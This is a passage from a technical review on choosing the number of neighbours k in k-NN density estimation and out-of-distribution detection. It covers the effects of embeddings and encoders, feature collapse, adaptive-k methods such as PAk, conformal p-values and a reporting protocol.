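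Sykes and colleagues also argue that the usual precision is a poor quantity to estimate, however well k is chosen. In theory, it is the share of generated samples that fall where real data can occur at all. A bell curve never reaches zero, so the true precision of one bell curve against another is 1, no matter how far apart they are. Estimated precision falls as they move apart only because a finite number of balls misses the thin tails. In such cases, k affects the accuracy of the estimate and also helps determine how rare a region can be and still count as supported.

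### Thirty criteria that every score failed in part

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) expect a score near 0 for two bell curves that barely overlap. This is one of 14 checks with artificial data that they applied to six realism scores and six variety scores. The checks have 30 pass criteria for each score. Some require only that the score rises and falls in the right places, while others require it to be within 0.05 of the correct value.

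Density did best, with 18 passes. Coverage had 13, precision 11 and recall 9. No score detected a large difference in one coordinate when many other coordinates were identical. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these scores can at most show which of several generators is best, not whether any of them is good.

They mostly used the k that each score's inventors recommended, such as 3 for precision. For density and coverage, they chose k with the coverage formula, up to 20. Some failures may therefore be due to the default k. For example, precision was too low for identical bell curves, and a larger k would raise it.

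Other failures have little to do with k. In one check, the real and generated data fill two cubes that share 20% of their volume, so the right score is 0.2. In 64 dimensions, shifting one cube by only 0.025 along each side reduces the shared volume to 20%. This moves the cube a total distance of about 0.2, while the nearest neighbour among 1,000 points is typically more than 2 away. The balls are therefore far too large to reveal the shift, even with k = 1. None of the 12 scores came close to the right score.

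Räisä and colleagues argue that a score that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones, which is their answer to the objection that real data look nothing like cubes and bell curves. This is a good reason to distrust a score's absolute values but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons, because a score that is wrong by a similar amount for two generators can still rank them correctly.

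Salvy and colleagues replied with both of their papers. In the one on clipped scores, they reran the checks and found that Clipped Density passed 19 criteria and Clipped Coverage 14. They dispute four of Clipped Coverage's failures. Two were narrow, with scores of 0.947 and 0.941 against a required 0.95. The other two come from a check in which the generator invents clusters that the real data lack. Clipped Coverage falls because fewer generated samples are left for the real clusters, which Salvy and colleagues consider correct for a score that measures how densely the generator covers the data. Seven results for the older scores changed in the rerun because the program draws different random samples in each session, so a difference of one or two passes means little.

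In the later paper, which introduced the correction for hubs, Salvy and colleagues attribute many of the failures to hubs.

The clipped scores still failed the check that varies the number of real and generated points in the two cubes. To pass, a score must stabilise once there are 1,000 points, and none of the original 12 scores did so either. The test with 80% real pictures could not reveal this kind of drift. Two studies with the same k and the same generator may therefore get different scores just because one uses 5,000 samples and the other uses 50,000.

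## How much does the estimate depend on the embedding?

A k-NN radius measures how close an input is to the training data in a particular embedding. Switching to another encoder or layer, or simply rescaling the embedding, can change which points are close, and sometimes no choice of k can undo the change.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that low density is not a property of an input alone, because it also depends on the coordinates that describe the input. Suppose an invertible function f gives each point x a new position f(x). The density there is

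$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|}$$

where the denominator measures how much f stretches the space around x. In one dimension, it is just the slope of f.

For example, suppose 1,000 reference points lie on a line from 0 to 2, with 800 spread evenly over the first half and 200 over the second. We then stretch the first half to ten times its length and leave the second half unchanged. This loses no information, because we can trace every point back to its original position.

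| | Query A, at 0.5 | Query B, at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Density before stretching | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Radius $r_{20}$ before stretching | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| Density after stretching | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Radius $r_{20}$ after stretching | 0.125 | 0.05 |

A has four times the density of B before the stretch and less than half the density of B afterwards. Changing k does not restore the original order, because both radii grow in proportion to k for every k up to about 200. Stretching the first half to a length of 1.6 and squeezing the second to 0.4 would instead have made the density the same everywhere.

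Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible function can rank points by density in almost any order. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, one such function makes the density at every point equal to its score. In two or more dimensions, another can swap the densities of a typical point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Training an encoder so that its embeddings follow a bell curve therefore doesn't guarantee that outliers end up in the tails.

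People usually choose an encoder because its distances carry meaning, not to mislead a detector. That is a good reason to use one, but the resulting claim is relative to the encoder. "This input has weak support" becomes "this input has weak support in the penultimate layer of this network". Le Lan and Dinh don't object to using prior knowledge to choose a representation, but they want people to state and justify it. Success on a benchmark is some justification, though only for unfamiliar inputs like those in the benchmark.

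Comparing two densities at the same point avoids the problem, because both contain the same stretching factor and it cancels. The ambiguity score of Li, Chen and colleagues makes roughly this kind of comparison between two categories. With k-NN estimates the factor cancels only approximately, because a ball in the new coordinates covers a different region. Detecting unfamiliar inputs this way requires a second density, that of the unfamiliar inputs. Sun and colleagues assumed in their theorem that this density is constant wherever familiar inputs are rare. But a density that is constant in one embedding is generally not constant in another, so this too is an assumption about a particular encoder.

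### When unfamiliar inputs land on familiar ones

Real encoders usually do lose information. A classifier only has to keep what separates its categories, so it can give an unfamiliar input x′ the same embedding as a familiar input x. Then

$$r_k(x') = r_k(x) \quad \text{for every } k$$

and no reference set can tell the two apart either. This is feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate it with two clusters of points on a plane. An unconstrained network squashed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

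High accuracy doesn't rule out feature collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, could recognise house numbers as unfamiliar. With an ordinary network, one version of the method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, although the network classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With a network designed to preserve distances, the AUROC was 0.959 and accuracy was 95.7%. The two networks also had different architectures, so the distance constraint may not explain the whole difference. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) also found, on data shaped like two interlocking crescents, that networks that performed equally well differed in whether their features had collapsed.

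Partial collapse is probably more common than exact overlap. It may be why the CIFAR-10 detector of Bahri and colleagues did worse than chance on house numbers. Label smoothing did not help that detector, but it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 pictures from 72% to 86% on a network trained on house numbers.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, explain why networks trained on a single kind of image are especially vulnerable. If every training picture is an X-ray, recognising an X-ray doesn't help to tell one diagnosis from another. They prove that a network which keeps only what it needs for classification discards all information about the kind of image, provided that this information is independent of the features that distinguish the categories. In their experiments, detectors on networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits as familiar. Random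 guessing would accept 95%, so these networks evidently kept some of the information that the idealised network in the proof would lose.

### Training that preserves distances

One remedy is to train the encoder so that it cannot bring different inputs too close together. Many networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, so that the layer computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most c, and c is below 1, then

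$$(1-c)\,\|x-y\| \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(y)\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-y\|$$

The lower limit rules out exact collapse. Spectral normalisation, which restricts how much a layer's weights can stretch its input, keeps c small. However, the guarantee weakens with every layer. With c = 0.5 and 20 layers, the network could still shrink a distance to about a millionth of its original size.

People often allow c to exceed 1, which removes the guarantee. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that this tends to work better, and partly explains why by proving that, under fairly mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs.

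In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of these changes, but estimated density with one bell curve per category instead of nearest neighbours. They trained three networks on handwritten digits, including ambiguous ones, and tested them on pictures of clothing. Two older networks without residual connections had AUROCs of 71% and 89%, while a residual network with spectral normalisation had an AUROC of 99.9%.

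Spectral normalisation alone had a much smaller effect. On a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC by 1.8 points for house numbers and by about 0.4 points for two sets of everyday pictures. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, it added 5 points for one unfamiliar set and nothing for the other. Without spectral normalisation, the residual network scored 96% on house numbers, compared with 89% for a network without residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections matter more, although the two networks differ in other ways.

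Preserving distances between raw inputs is not always desirable, because those distances are a poor guide to resemblance. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that forcing a digit classifier to keep information about colour made it perform worse on coloured digits. It also found that training a network to reconstruct its inputs, another proposed remedy, did not prevent collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods of both types and found that the strength of some constraints was only weakly related to how well the network detected unfamiliar inputs.

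### Encoders trained on something else

Another remedy is to use an encoder trained without the categories. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 learn from unlabelled images and can keep information that a narrow classifier would discard. Yang and colleagues ran a k-NN detector on a pretrained encoder that they had not adjusted to the narrow datasets. The detector accepted only 0.9% of pictures from other domains, but 79.7% of pictures from the same domain that belonged to new categories, such as an unseen disease.

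Fine-tuning a pretrained network on the narrow dataset changed the relative size of the two error rates. With one such network, the FPR95 was 38.9% for pictures from other domains and 61.8% for pictures from new categories. Yang and colleagues therefore use both embeddings. A k-NN filter with k = 50 first rejects pictures that lie far from the training data in DINOv2's embedding, and a second detector checks the rest in the classifier's own embedding.

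General-purpose encoders also differ in the information they capture. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) estimated the density of CIFAR-10 embeddings from three encoders. It used diffusion models rather than nearest neighbours, but the AUROC figures in the table still show what information each embedding contains.

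| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

Each of the three encoders is best in one column. DINOv2 is the best at detecting new categories but nearly useless for detecting corruption. Bhuyan attributes the poor result on corruption to training that makes DINOv2's features insensitive to such changes. This is a weakness only if a blurred photograph of a cat should count as unfamiliar.

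Density rankings of familiar pictures also differ between encoders. When Bhuyan ranked CIFAR-10 test pictures by estimated density, the Spearman correlation between any two encoders' rankings was between 0.17 and 0.39. If the scores followed a joint bell curve, as in the earlier table of flagged points, and a detector flagged the 5% of pictures with the lowest density, only about 10% to 19% of the pictures flagged with one encoder would also be flagged with another.

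Even within one network, the choice of layer matters. Bahri and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, then measured how well the k-NN radius detected CIFAR-100 pictures. Without label smoothing, the AUROC was 47% for the category scores, 72% for the penultimate layer and 58% two layers before that. When the task was to detect handwritten characters instead, the earliest of these layers did best, at 99%. Later layers keep less of an image's appearance, which is enough on its own to tell a handwritten character from a face.

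### Shared directions in language-model embeddings

Embeddings from language models often point in similar directions, which researchers call anisotropy, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, and that the individual vectors are at right angles to the shared one and to each other. Any two embeddings then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, even if the texts are unrelated. A cosine distance of 0.1 therefore means little unless we know the typical distance for that model.

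Centring subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, which removes the shared part. It doesn't change Euclidean distances, because every point moves by the same amount, but it can reorder neighbours by cosine distance. For example, measured from the origin, a query at (1, 10) is 11 degrees from text a at (3, 10) and half a degree from text b at (1, 11). If the average embedding is (0, 10), centring moves the query to (1, 0), a to (3, 0) and b to (1, 1). Now a is in the same direction as the query, and b is 45 degrees away.

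Whitening rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. If one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have 1, that coordinate contributes 54% of the average squared distance. After whitening, it contributes 0.13%. This helps if the large coordinate was irrelevant, but whitening amplifies directions that contain mostly noise. It also tends to make distances more nearly equal, because more directions contribute substantially to them.

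Whitening scales all volumes by the same factor, so it leaves the ranking by true density unchanged. If the ranking by k-NN radius changes, it is because the balls now cover different regions and contain different neighbours. Dividing embeddings by their lengths is more drastic, since it discards the lengths.

Projecting the embeddings onto fewer directions can only shorten distances, so every k-NN radius shrinks or stays the same, and the threshold has to be recalculated. Projection can also cause a mild form of feature collapse. Principal component analysis, the usual method, keeps the directions in which the training data vary most, but an unfamiliar input may differ from the training data in exactly the directions this method drops.

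Bhuyan's experiment suggests that simple rescaling often matters less than the encoder, at least for images. Bhuyan centred each coordinate and divided it by its standard deviation. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of about 0.92 with the original, far higher than the correlation between encoders. By the same calculation as before, the two rankings would still disagree on roughly three in ten flagged pictures. Normalising the length of the embeddings can matter much more, and had a 61-point effect in the experiments of Sun and colleagues.

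### What the reference set contains

Support can be measured with a different encoder from the model under study. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, embedded the ImageNet training images with six external encoders and used the distances to judge the predictions of six ImageNet classifiers. They discarded the predictions with the weakest support and measured how much accuracy rose among the rest, on a scale from 0 for no gain to 1 for the largest possible gain. On held-out images, the larger of two DINOv2 encoders scored 0.38 to 0.45, depending on the classifier, while the MobileNet-V2 encoder scored 0.17 to 0.22.

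Kazanskii and Kasianov credit most of this difference to DINOv2's 142 million training images. They note that MobileNet-V2 did worse even though its embeddings had more coordinates (1,000 versus 768). But ImageNet also has 1,000 categories, so those coordinates are probably MobileNet's category scores. Bahri and colleagues' results suggest that category scores can be a poor choice of layer whatever the training data.

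The best k also depended on the encoder. It was 1 for MobileNet-V2 and the older DINO encoders, 2 to 4 for the smaller DINOv2 encoder, and 7 to 60 for the larger one. A value tuned for one encoder may therefore be wrong for another.

An external encoder also changes what the estimate means. A short radius then shows that the encoder places training pictures near the input, but the classifier may treat those pictures quite differently. This can help, because the encoder may separate inputs that the classifier has merged, but it can also pick up differences that have no effect on the classifier.

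For language models, the reference set usually has to be a sample of the training data. Kazanskii and Kasianov point out that text has no natural unit to embed, so the user must also decide how long each passage should be. A sample can also miss small groups. If 30 training documents cover a rare topic, a 1% sample has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Reducing k doesn't help when the sample has no documents on the topic.

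Some methods change the number of neighbours, k, and the sample of training embeddings together. NNGuide, a detector described in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), uses one fraction to set both the number of training embeddings it keeps and k. A user who varies that fraction cannot tell which of the two changes affected the result.

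Duplicates have the opposite effect to missing groups. If a web page appears 50 times in the reference set, a query that closely resembles it has a radius near zero for every k up to 50, even if nothing else in the data is similar. Someone who wants to know how varied the nearby training data are should remove the copies, but someone who suspects that the model has memorised the page should keep them, because the repetition is part of the evidence.

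A single threshold can be unfair when categories differ in size, because the smaller category tends to have longer radii at any k. Suppose 95% of the reference set belongs to one category and 5% to another that is spread just as widely. If the radii vary little within each category, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs can reject almost all of the smaller category. Setting a separate threshold for each category would avoid this, but it requires knowing or predicting which category an input belongs to.

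### Embedding against k

The four classifiers in the radar study, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. The table compares how much the share of flagged images changed with k and how much it changed between classifiers.

| Test images | Number | Largest change across k = 1, 10 and 100 for one classifier | Range across classifiers at a fixed k |
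|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 1,345 | 8 points | 43–48 points |
| Real, ordinary angles | 1,345 | 12 points | 16–18 points |
| Real, steep angle | 114 | 19 points | 9–18 points |

On the two larger sets, retraining the network changed the result more than changing k by a factor of 100 did. On the steep-angle images, k mattered at least as much as retraining, though that set is small. The four classifiers were chosen from 50 to cover a range of accuracies, so they are not a random sample.

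Other experiments also suggest that, for average results over a whole test set, the embedding usually matters more than k. Bahri and colleagues describe the effect of k as "rather small", while their choice of layer changed AUROC by up to 25 points on CIFAR-100 images. In the flow-matching study, the choice of image features likewise changed the correlation with path energy more than k did. None of these comparisons is perfectly fair, because there is no common scale for comparing a change of encoder with a change of k.

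For individual points, k can matter as much as the embedding, as with the isolated group of ten or the 50 copies of one page, and a better encoder may not change that. But varying k cannot reveal a bad embedding. If an encoder places house numbers among CIFAR-10 pictures, the house numbers can get high density estimates at k = 1, k = 50 and k = 500, because all three estimates share the embedding's error.

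## How should k be chosen and reported?

*Density estimation via binless multidimensional integration* (Carli, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes the best choice of a smoothing parameter such as k as a long-standing open problem in statistics. No rule gives the best k for every purpose, but a researcher can narrow the range by first deciding how many similar training examples should count as support and how large the smallest legitimate category is. The usual methods for choosing k within that range need different information and fail in different ways.

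| Way of choosing k | What it needs | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on outliers | Unfamiliar inputs, real or synthetic | One search | k suits those particular outliers |
| Fixed share of n or of category size | A share that worked before | None | The share doesn't carry over to new datasets |
| Average over several k | A list of values | None | Disagreements disappear in the average |
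| One neighbour in random subsamples | A subsample size | One small search per subsample | The subsample size takes over the role of k |
| Separate k for each category | Category labels | Little | The formulas are rules of thumb |
| Separate k for each point | The intrinsic dimension | A statistical test per point | Errors in the dimension change k |

### Tuning k with and without outliers

The most direct method is to collect unfamiliar inputs, measure AUROC or FPR95 for several values of k, and keep the best k. One search for the largest k is enough, because its neighbour list contains all the shorter ones. The inputs used to choose k must be separate from those in the final test, as they are in OpenOOD. Without real outliers, researchers can make synthetic ones by adding noise to familiar inputs, as Du did in the object-detection sweep. The choice of k then depends on which outliers they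 make. Strong noise may push an input away from all the training data, so that almost any k detects it, while an unknown species of fish may sit next to a few mislabelled examples, so a small k may miss it.

Niihori and colleagues write that splitting the data cannot determine k when only familiar examples are available. This is true for detection, because we can't use familiar examples to measure how many outliers each k would miss. But we can use them to find which k gives the best density estimate, by fitting the density to some of the examples for each k and checking how much density it assigns to the rest.

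This test doesn't work directly on the plain k-NN estimate, which doesn't integrate to 1, so a value of k could score well just by overestimating the density everywhere. Olsen, Lindrup and Mørup (2024), in *Think Global, Adapt Local*, found that the estimate was substantially too high on three two-dimensional datasets, whether the formula used k or k − 1. They normalised it by numerical integration, which is practical in two dimensions but not in 512.

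Their own method places a bell-shaped bump on every training point and sets the bump's width in each direction from that point's K nearest neighbours. The bumps add up to a proper density. An automatic search chooses one K for the whole dataset, so only the bumps' shape adapts to each point. With K tuned separately for each method, this method predicted new two-dimensional points better than the corrected k-NN estimate did. On five real datasets with 6 to 63 measurements per example, it did better than the neural density estimators on two and worse on three.

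The method would be hard to use on long embeddings. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, so going from 63 to 512 coordinates makes it over 500 times as large. Olsen and colleagues also suggest that K should be at least the number of coordinates, and 512 is more than the number of training images in a CIFAR-100 category. They recommend reducing the dimension first.

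### Averages and random subsamples

Averaging over several values of k avoids relying on a single one, but the set of values still has to be chosen. The radii have different scales at different k, so averaging each input's rank among familiar inputs is safer than averaging the radii.

Averaging estimates across several values of k adds little precision because the neighbour lists overlap. Where the density is uniform, the noise in the estimated log density is about 0.32 at k = 10, 0.10 at k = 100 and 0.03 at k = 1,000. Averaging all three gives about 0.12, slightly worse than k = 100 alone. Averaging can also hide the most interesting cases. A query in an isolated group of ten may rank near the top at k = 10 and near the bottom at k = 100, so its average rank would look unremarkable.

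Another approach draws a random subsample of m reference points, finds the query's single nearest neighbour among them, and averages this distance over many subsamples. This is an average over k in disguise. The nearest neighbour in the subsample is the k-th nearest in the full set with a probability of approximately

$$\frac{m}{n}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k-1}$$

With n = 50,000 and m = 500, the average k is 100, but k is 10 or less in about a tenth of subsamples and above 229 in another tenth. Searching a hundred such subsamples takes as many distance calculations as searching the full set once.

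The spread in k can change a ranking. In the earlier example with 10,000 points, query A lay in an isolated group of ten and query B at the edge of a large cluster, and A had the shorter radius at k = 10. Subsamples of 1,000 points also give an average k of 10, but 35% of them contain no points from A's group. Averaged over all subsamples, the distance is about 1.1 at A and 0.18 at B, so B ranks as denser.

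### A separate k for each category

Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe each category by a set of cones that start at its centre. Each cone points at one training example and is just wide enough to reach that example's k-th nearest neighbour by angle. Its maximum length depends on how far familiar examples extend in that direction. An input that falls outside every cone counts as unfamiliar.

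Their method for choosing k, called Adaptive k, starts from a quarter of the category's N examples and rescales it for the number of coordinates d:

$$k = \frac{N}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\log(N/d)}$$

It then adjusts k again by comparing the category's distances with those of evenly spread artificial points. Before this second adjustment, the formula gives about 380 for a CIFAR-10 category and about 125 for a CIFAR-100 category, using 512 coordinates and natural logarithms. The formula can also fail, giving a negative number for 500 examples with 2,048 coordinates.

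As the fixed k increased, FPR95 fell steeply, reached a minimum and then rose slowly. Adaptive k came very close to that minimum on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without needing outliers for tuning. This shows that adaptive k can save the work of tuning, but not that it detects more outliers than a well-chosen fixed k.

On CIFAR-100 with contrastive training and a ResNet-50, the full method had an average FPR95 of 36.09%, better than k-NN (46.29%) and the best competitor (41.77%). On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and a ResNet-18, it did worse than k-NN, at 59.17% against 44.89%. Neither result isolates the effect of k, because the two detectors also use different shapes. Vapsi and colleagues also used familiar test images to set the cones' lengths, which may have made their results look better than they should.

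### A separate k for each point

Physicists have developed a more principled method for choosing k, because they often need the free energy of a molecule's configurations, which is essentially minus the logarithm of their density. Rodriguez, d'Errico, Facco and Laio (2018) introduced this method as the point-adaptive k-NN estimator, PAk. As Carli and Laio (2021) explain in *Statistically Unbiased Free Energy Estimates from Biased Simulations*, PAk increases k for each point until a statistical test detects a change in density, then keeps the largest k that passed.

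The test compares the ball around the point with a ball around its k-th neighbour. If both balls contain k points and have volumes $V_i$ and $V_j$, the usual likelihood-ratio statistic is

$$2k \ln \frac{(V_i+V_j)^2}{4V_iV_j}$$

The statistic is zero when the volumes are equal. By default, the program in d'Errico's *Source code for Pipeline.PAk* stops when the statistic exceeds 23.93, which would happen by chance about once in a million tests. The program considers at most 1,000 neighbours.

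With this limit, the two densities can differ by up to a factor of 11 at k = 10, a factor of 2 at k = 100 and 24% at k = 1,000 without the test detecting it. "Constant density" therefore means that no difference was detectable with the available points.

PAk then corrects for the remaining change. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the density as a function of neighbour number, and extrapolates to zero neighbours. The standard error of the result is

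$$\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k-1)}}$$

or about 0.20 for k = 100, twice the noise of the plain estimate. The correction reduces bias but adds noise.

Adaptive rules for choosing k can give opposite results for the same point. PAk chooses k to cover a region of even density. For query A, it would stop at k = 10, because the eleventh neighbour belongs to the cluster and the two balls there differ about 200-fold in area. It would then report a high density. The rule that Niihori and colleagues describe, which keeps the k with the highest anomaly score, chose k = 11 and made A look isolated.

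The intrinsic dimension affects even the ranking here, because it affects which k each point gets. By default, d'Errico's program sets the dimension to the number of coordinates. With 512 coordinates, a 1% difference in radius then looks like a 160-fold difference in density, and the test fails at only four neighbours. A user with neural embeddings should therefore estimate the dimension first, despite the difficulties described earlier.

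Carli and Laio tested PAk on 10,000 points from a known two-dimensional distribution. It was more accurate, especially in sparse regions, than k-NN with k fixed at 180, the average of the values PAk chose. PAk also agreed well with the true density in a six-dimensional test. According to *DADApy* (2022), which presents a software package that includes PAk, the method is designed for data with a fairly small intrinsic dimension. Carli's thesis lists as further drawbacks that the estimates are rough and defined only at the sample points. To score a new input, Carli and Laio temporarily add it to the sample and run the procedure for that point.

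Carli and colleagues address PAk's roughness with its successor, BMTI. It keeps a separate k for each point, estimates the difference in log density between neighbouring points, and finds the log densities that best fit all the differences. The resulting log densities include an unknown constant, which doesn't affect rankings. In tests with up to 20 dimensions, BMTI beat the other estimators, including k-NN with fixed and adaptive neighbourhoods. The tests measured the accuracy of density values, so they don't show whether a separate k for each point would help to detect unfamiliar inputs.

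### From a radius to a known error rate

A long radius has no fixed meaning, but its rank among familiar inputs does. We set aside m familiar inputs that were not used to train the encoder and measure their radii, $R_1$ to $R_m$, in the same reference set. For a new input with radius r, the conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } R_i \text{ that are at least } r}{m+1}$$

If 19 of 999 held-out inputs have a radius at least as long, p is 20/1,000 = 0.02.

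When a new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any position in the combined ranking. A rule that flags every input with p ≤ 0.05 will therefore flag at most 5% of such inputs on average. This holds for any k fixed in advance, any encoder and any number of dimensions, even if the density estimate is inaccurate.

The 5% is an average over possible held-out samples. The actual rate for one sample typically differs from 5% by about 0.3 percentage points when m = 5,000 and by about 2 percentage points when m = 100. The 5% is also an average over all categories, and the rate in a small category can be much higher, as described earlier.

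The p-value doesn't show how many unfamiliar inputs the rule will catch. If an encoder places house numbers exactly where it places CIFAR-10 pictures, the rule flags 5% of the house numbers too, and the guarantee still holds. Measuring how many unfamiliar inputs of a given kind the rule catches requires examples of that kind.

The value p is also not the probability that an input is familiar. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the rule flags 60% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. It then flags 60 unfamiliar inputs and about 495 familiar ones, so only about 11% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar.

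### When the data choose k

The guarantee can fail if we try several values of k for each input and keep the smallest p-value. With four values of k and a 5% limit for each, as many as 20% of familiar inputs could trigger an alarm. One solution is to lower each limit to 1.25%. Another is to apply the same selection rule to the held-out inputs. If the rule picks the k with the highest anomaly score, that maximum is itself an anomaly score, so ranking the new input's maximum among the held-out maxima gives a valid p-value.

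Niihori and colleagues test whether the new input's signal equals the average signal of its k neighbours, assuming that each observation is a true signal plus normally distributed noise with known covariance. An ordinary test gives too many false alarms, because the program has already used the same data to find the neighbours, flag the input and perhaps choose k. Their selective-inference test calculates the p-value only among the noise patterns that would have led to the same choices.

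In simulations with 100 to 1,000 two-dimensional points, the selective test kept the false-alarm rate within 5%, both with k = 1 and when the program chose k from 1, 2, 5 and 10, while the ordinary test did not. A standard correction for every possible set of neighbours also controlled false alarms but detected almost nothing. For 10 neighbours out of 1,000, it multiplies the p-value by about $10^{23}$. The selective test also worked on ten datasets with 4 to 10 measurements per example. The experiments with neural embeddings of industrial photographs used only k = 1, so they don't test the choice of k.

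A significant result in this test doesn't necessarily mean weak support, because if the noise is small, even an ordinary photograph in a dense region may differ significantly from the average of its neighbours. The conformal p-value is a more direct test of support, since it compares the new input's radius with those of other familiar inputs.

Calibration can also set the number of neighbours. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) builds sets of category labels that should contain the correct one 95% of the time. For each calibration image, it counts how many neighbours it must examine to find the correct label. A high percentile of these counts becomes the number of neighbours whose labels go into the set for a new image. A second score, based on how similar the neighbours are, then removes some labels. Both steps can exclude the correct label, so they share the permitted 5% of errors.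 If the first step is allowed 2%, for example, its cut-off is roughly the 98th percentile.

The user still sets a limit on how far each search extends. Feng and colleagues tried limits of 15, 25, 50 and 100 on 11 image datasets. For the first score, the average number of labels stayed about the same above a limit of roughly 40. For the second, higher limits gave larger sets, while the balance between categories stopped improving at 50. With very low limits, coverage fell below 95% for both scores.

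The main experiments used the calibration images for the neighbour search, leaving out the image in question, which removes the formal guarantee. In a check on three datasets with separate images for calibration and neighbour search, coverage was 95.3% to 95.8%, compared with 95.1% to 95.4% in the main setting. Even with separate images, the guarantee doesn't cover an image from an unknown category, because it concerns the correct label and such an image has none.

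### A protocol for 50,000 embeddings

Suppose we have a classifier's embeddings of 50,000 training pictures, split equally among ten categories, and of 10,000 more pictures from the same source. We want to know which new inputs fall where training data is sparse. The counts below are invented to show how to read the results.

First, we choose the layer, normalise the embeddings and split the further pictures into 5,000 for calibration and 5,000 for comparison. If we also want the radius of a training picture, we search for k + 1 neighbours and use the picture's identifier to remove it from the results. Removing everything at distance zero would also remove its exact copies, which we want to count separately.

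We then look for duplicates by pairing each training picture with its nearest neighbour and inspecting the pairs, closest first, until they no longer show the same image. Suppose this removes 2,000 pictures and leaves n = 48,000. We also remove held-out pictures that are duplicates of training pictures, because they would make the calibration radii too short.

Next, we find the 1,000 nearest neighbours of every held-out picture and record the radius at k = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. An exact search needs 480 million distances, which is a small job for a graphics processor. We increase k tenfold each time because smaller increases would barely change the radius. With 100 categories instead of ten, 1,000 neighbours would span at least two categories, so we would stop at k = 100.

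For each k, the threshold is the 4,751st shortest of the 5,000 calibration radii, so about 250 of the 5,000 comparison pictures should exceed it. Suppose exactly 250 do at every k. If 190 pictures exceed the threshold at both k = 10 and k = 100, then 310 exceed it at one or both, and the overlap is 190/310, or 61%. If only 110 exceed it at both k = 10 and k = 1,000, the overlap is 110/390, or 28%.

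To see how much of this is chance, we split the reference set into two random halves of 24,000 and repeat the calibration with k = 5, 50 and 500. Halving k along with the reference set keeps the balls about the same size. If the two halves give an overlap of 56% at k = 50, moving from k = 10 to k = 100 changes the verdicts no more than a new sample would. The overlap of 28% at k = 1,000 is a real effect of k. Repeating the analysis with a tenth of the pictures shows whether the verdicts also depend on the size of the reference set.

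The pictures whose verdicts change deserve a look, because the pattern suggests a cause:

| Flagged at small k | Flagged at large k | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Few similar training pictures at any scale |
| No | Yes | A small isolated group, or a missed duplicate |
| Yes | No | No close match, but many moderately similar pictures |

Finally, we repeat the analysis with a differently trained encoder, such as DINOv2, and calibrate new thresholds. Judging by Bhuyan's comparison of encoders, the overlap between encoders will probably be much lower than the overlap between values of k. If we flag a picture when either encoder gives p ≤ 0.025, the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% on average.

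Combining several encoders can also detect more unfamiliar pictures. In *DSDE*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) converted k-NN scores from seven networks into p-values and combined them with a correction for multiple tests. On CIFAR-10, the average share of unfamiliar pictures accepted fell from 11.07% for the best single network to 3.31%. The drop on CIFAR-100 was proportionally smaller, from 48.75% to 41.28%.

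### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a claim about support if the paper gives:

- the encoder, the layer, the number of coordinates, the distance measure and any normalisation;
- the size of the reference set, how the researchers sampled it, what they did about duplicates, and the size of the smallest category;
- every k they tried, the rule that selected the final one, and the data that the rule used;
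- the number of held-out familiar inputs behind the threshold, and the false-alarm rate in each category;
- the overlap between the points flagged at different k, with different halves of the reference set and with a second encoder;
- the kinds of unfamiliar input on which they measured the detection rate;
- the dimension in the formula and how they estimated it, if they report density values or adapt k to each point.

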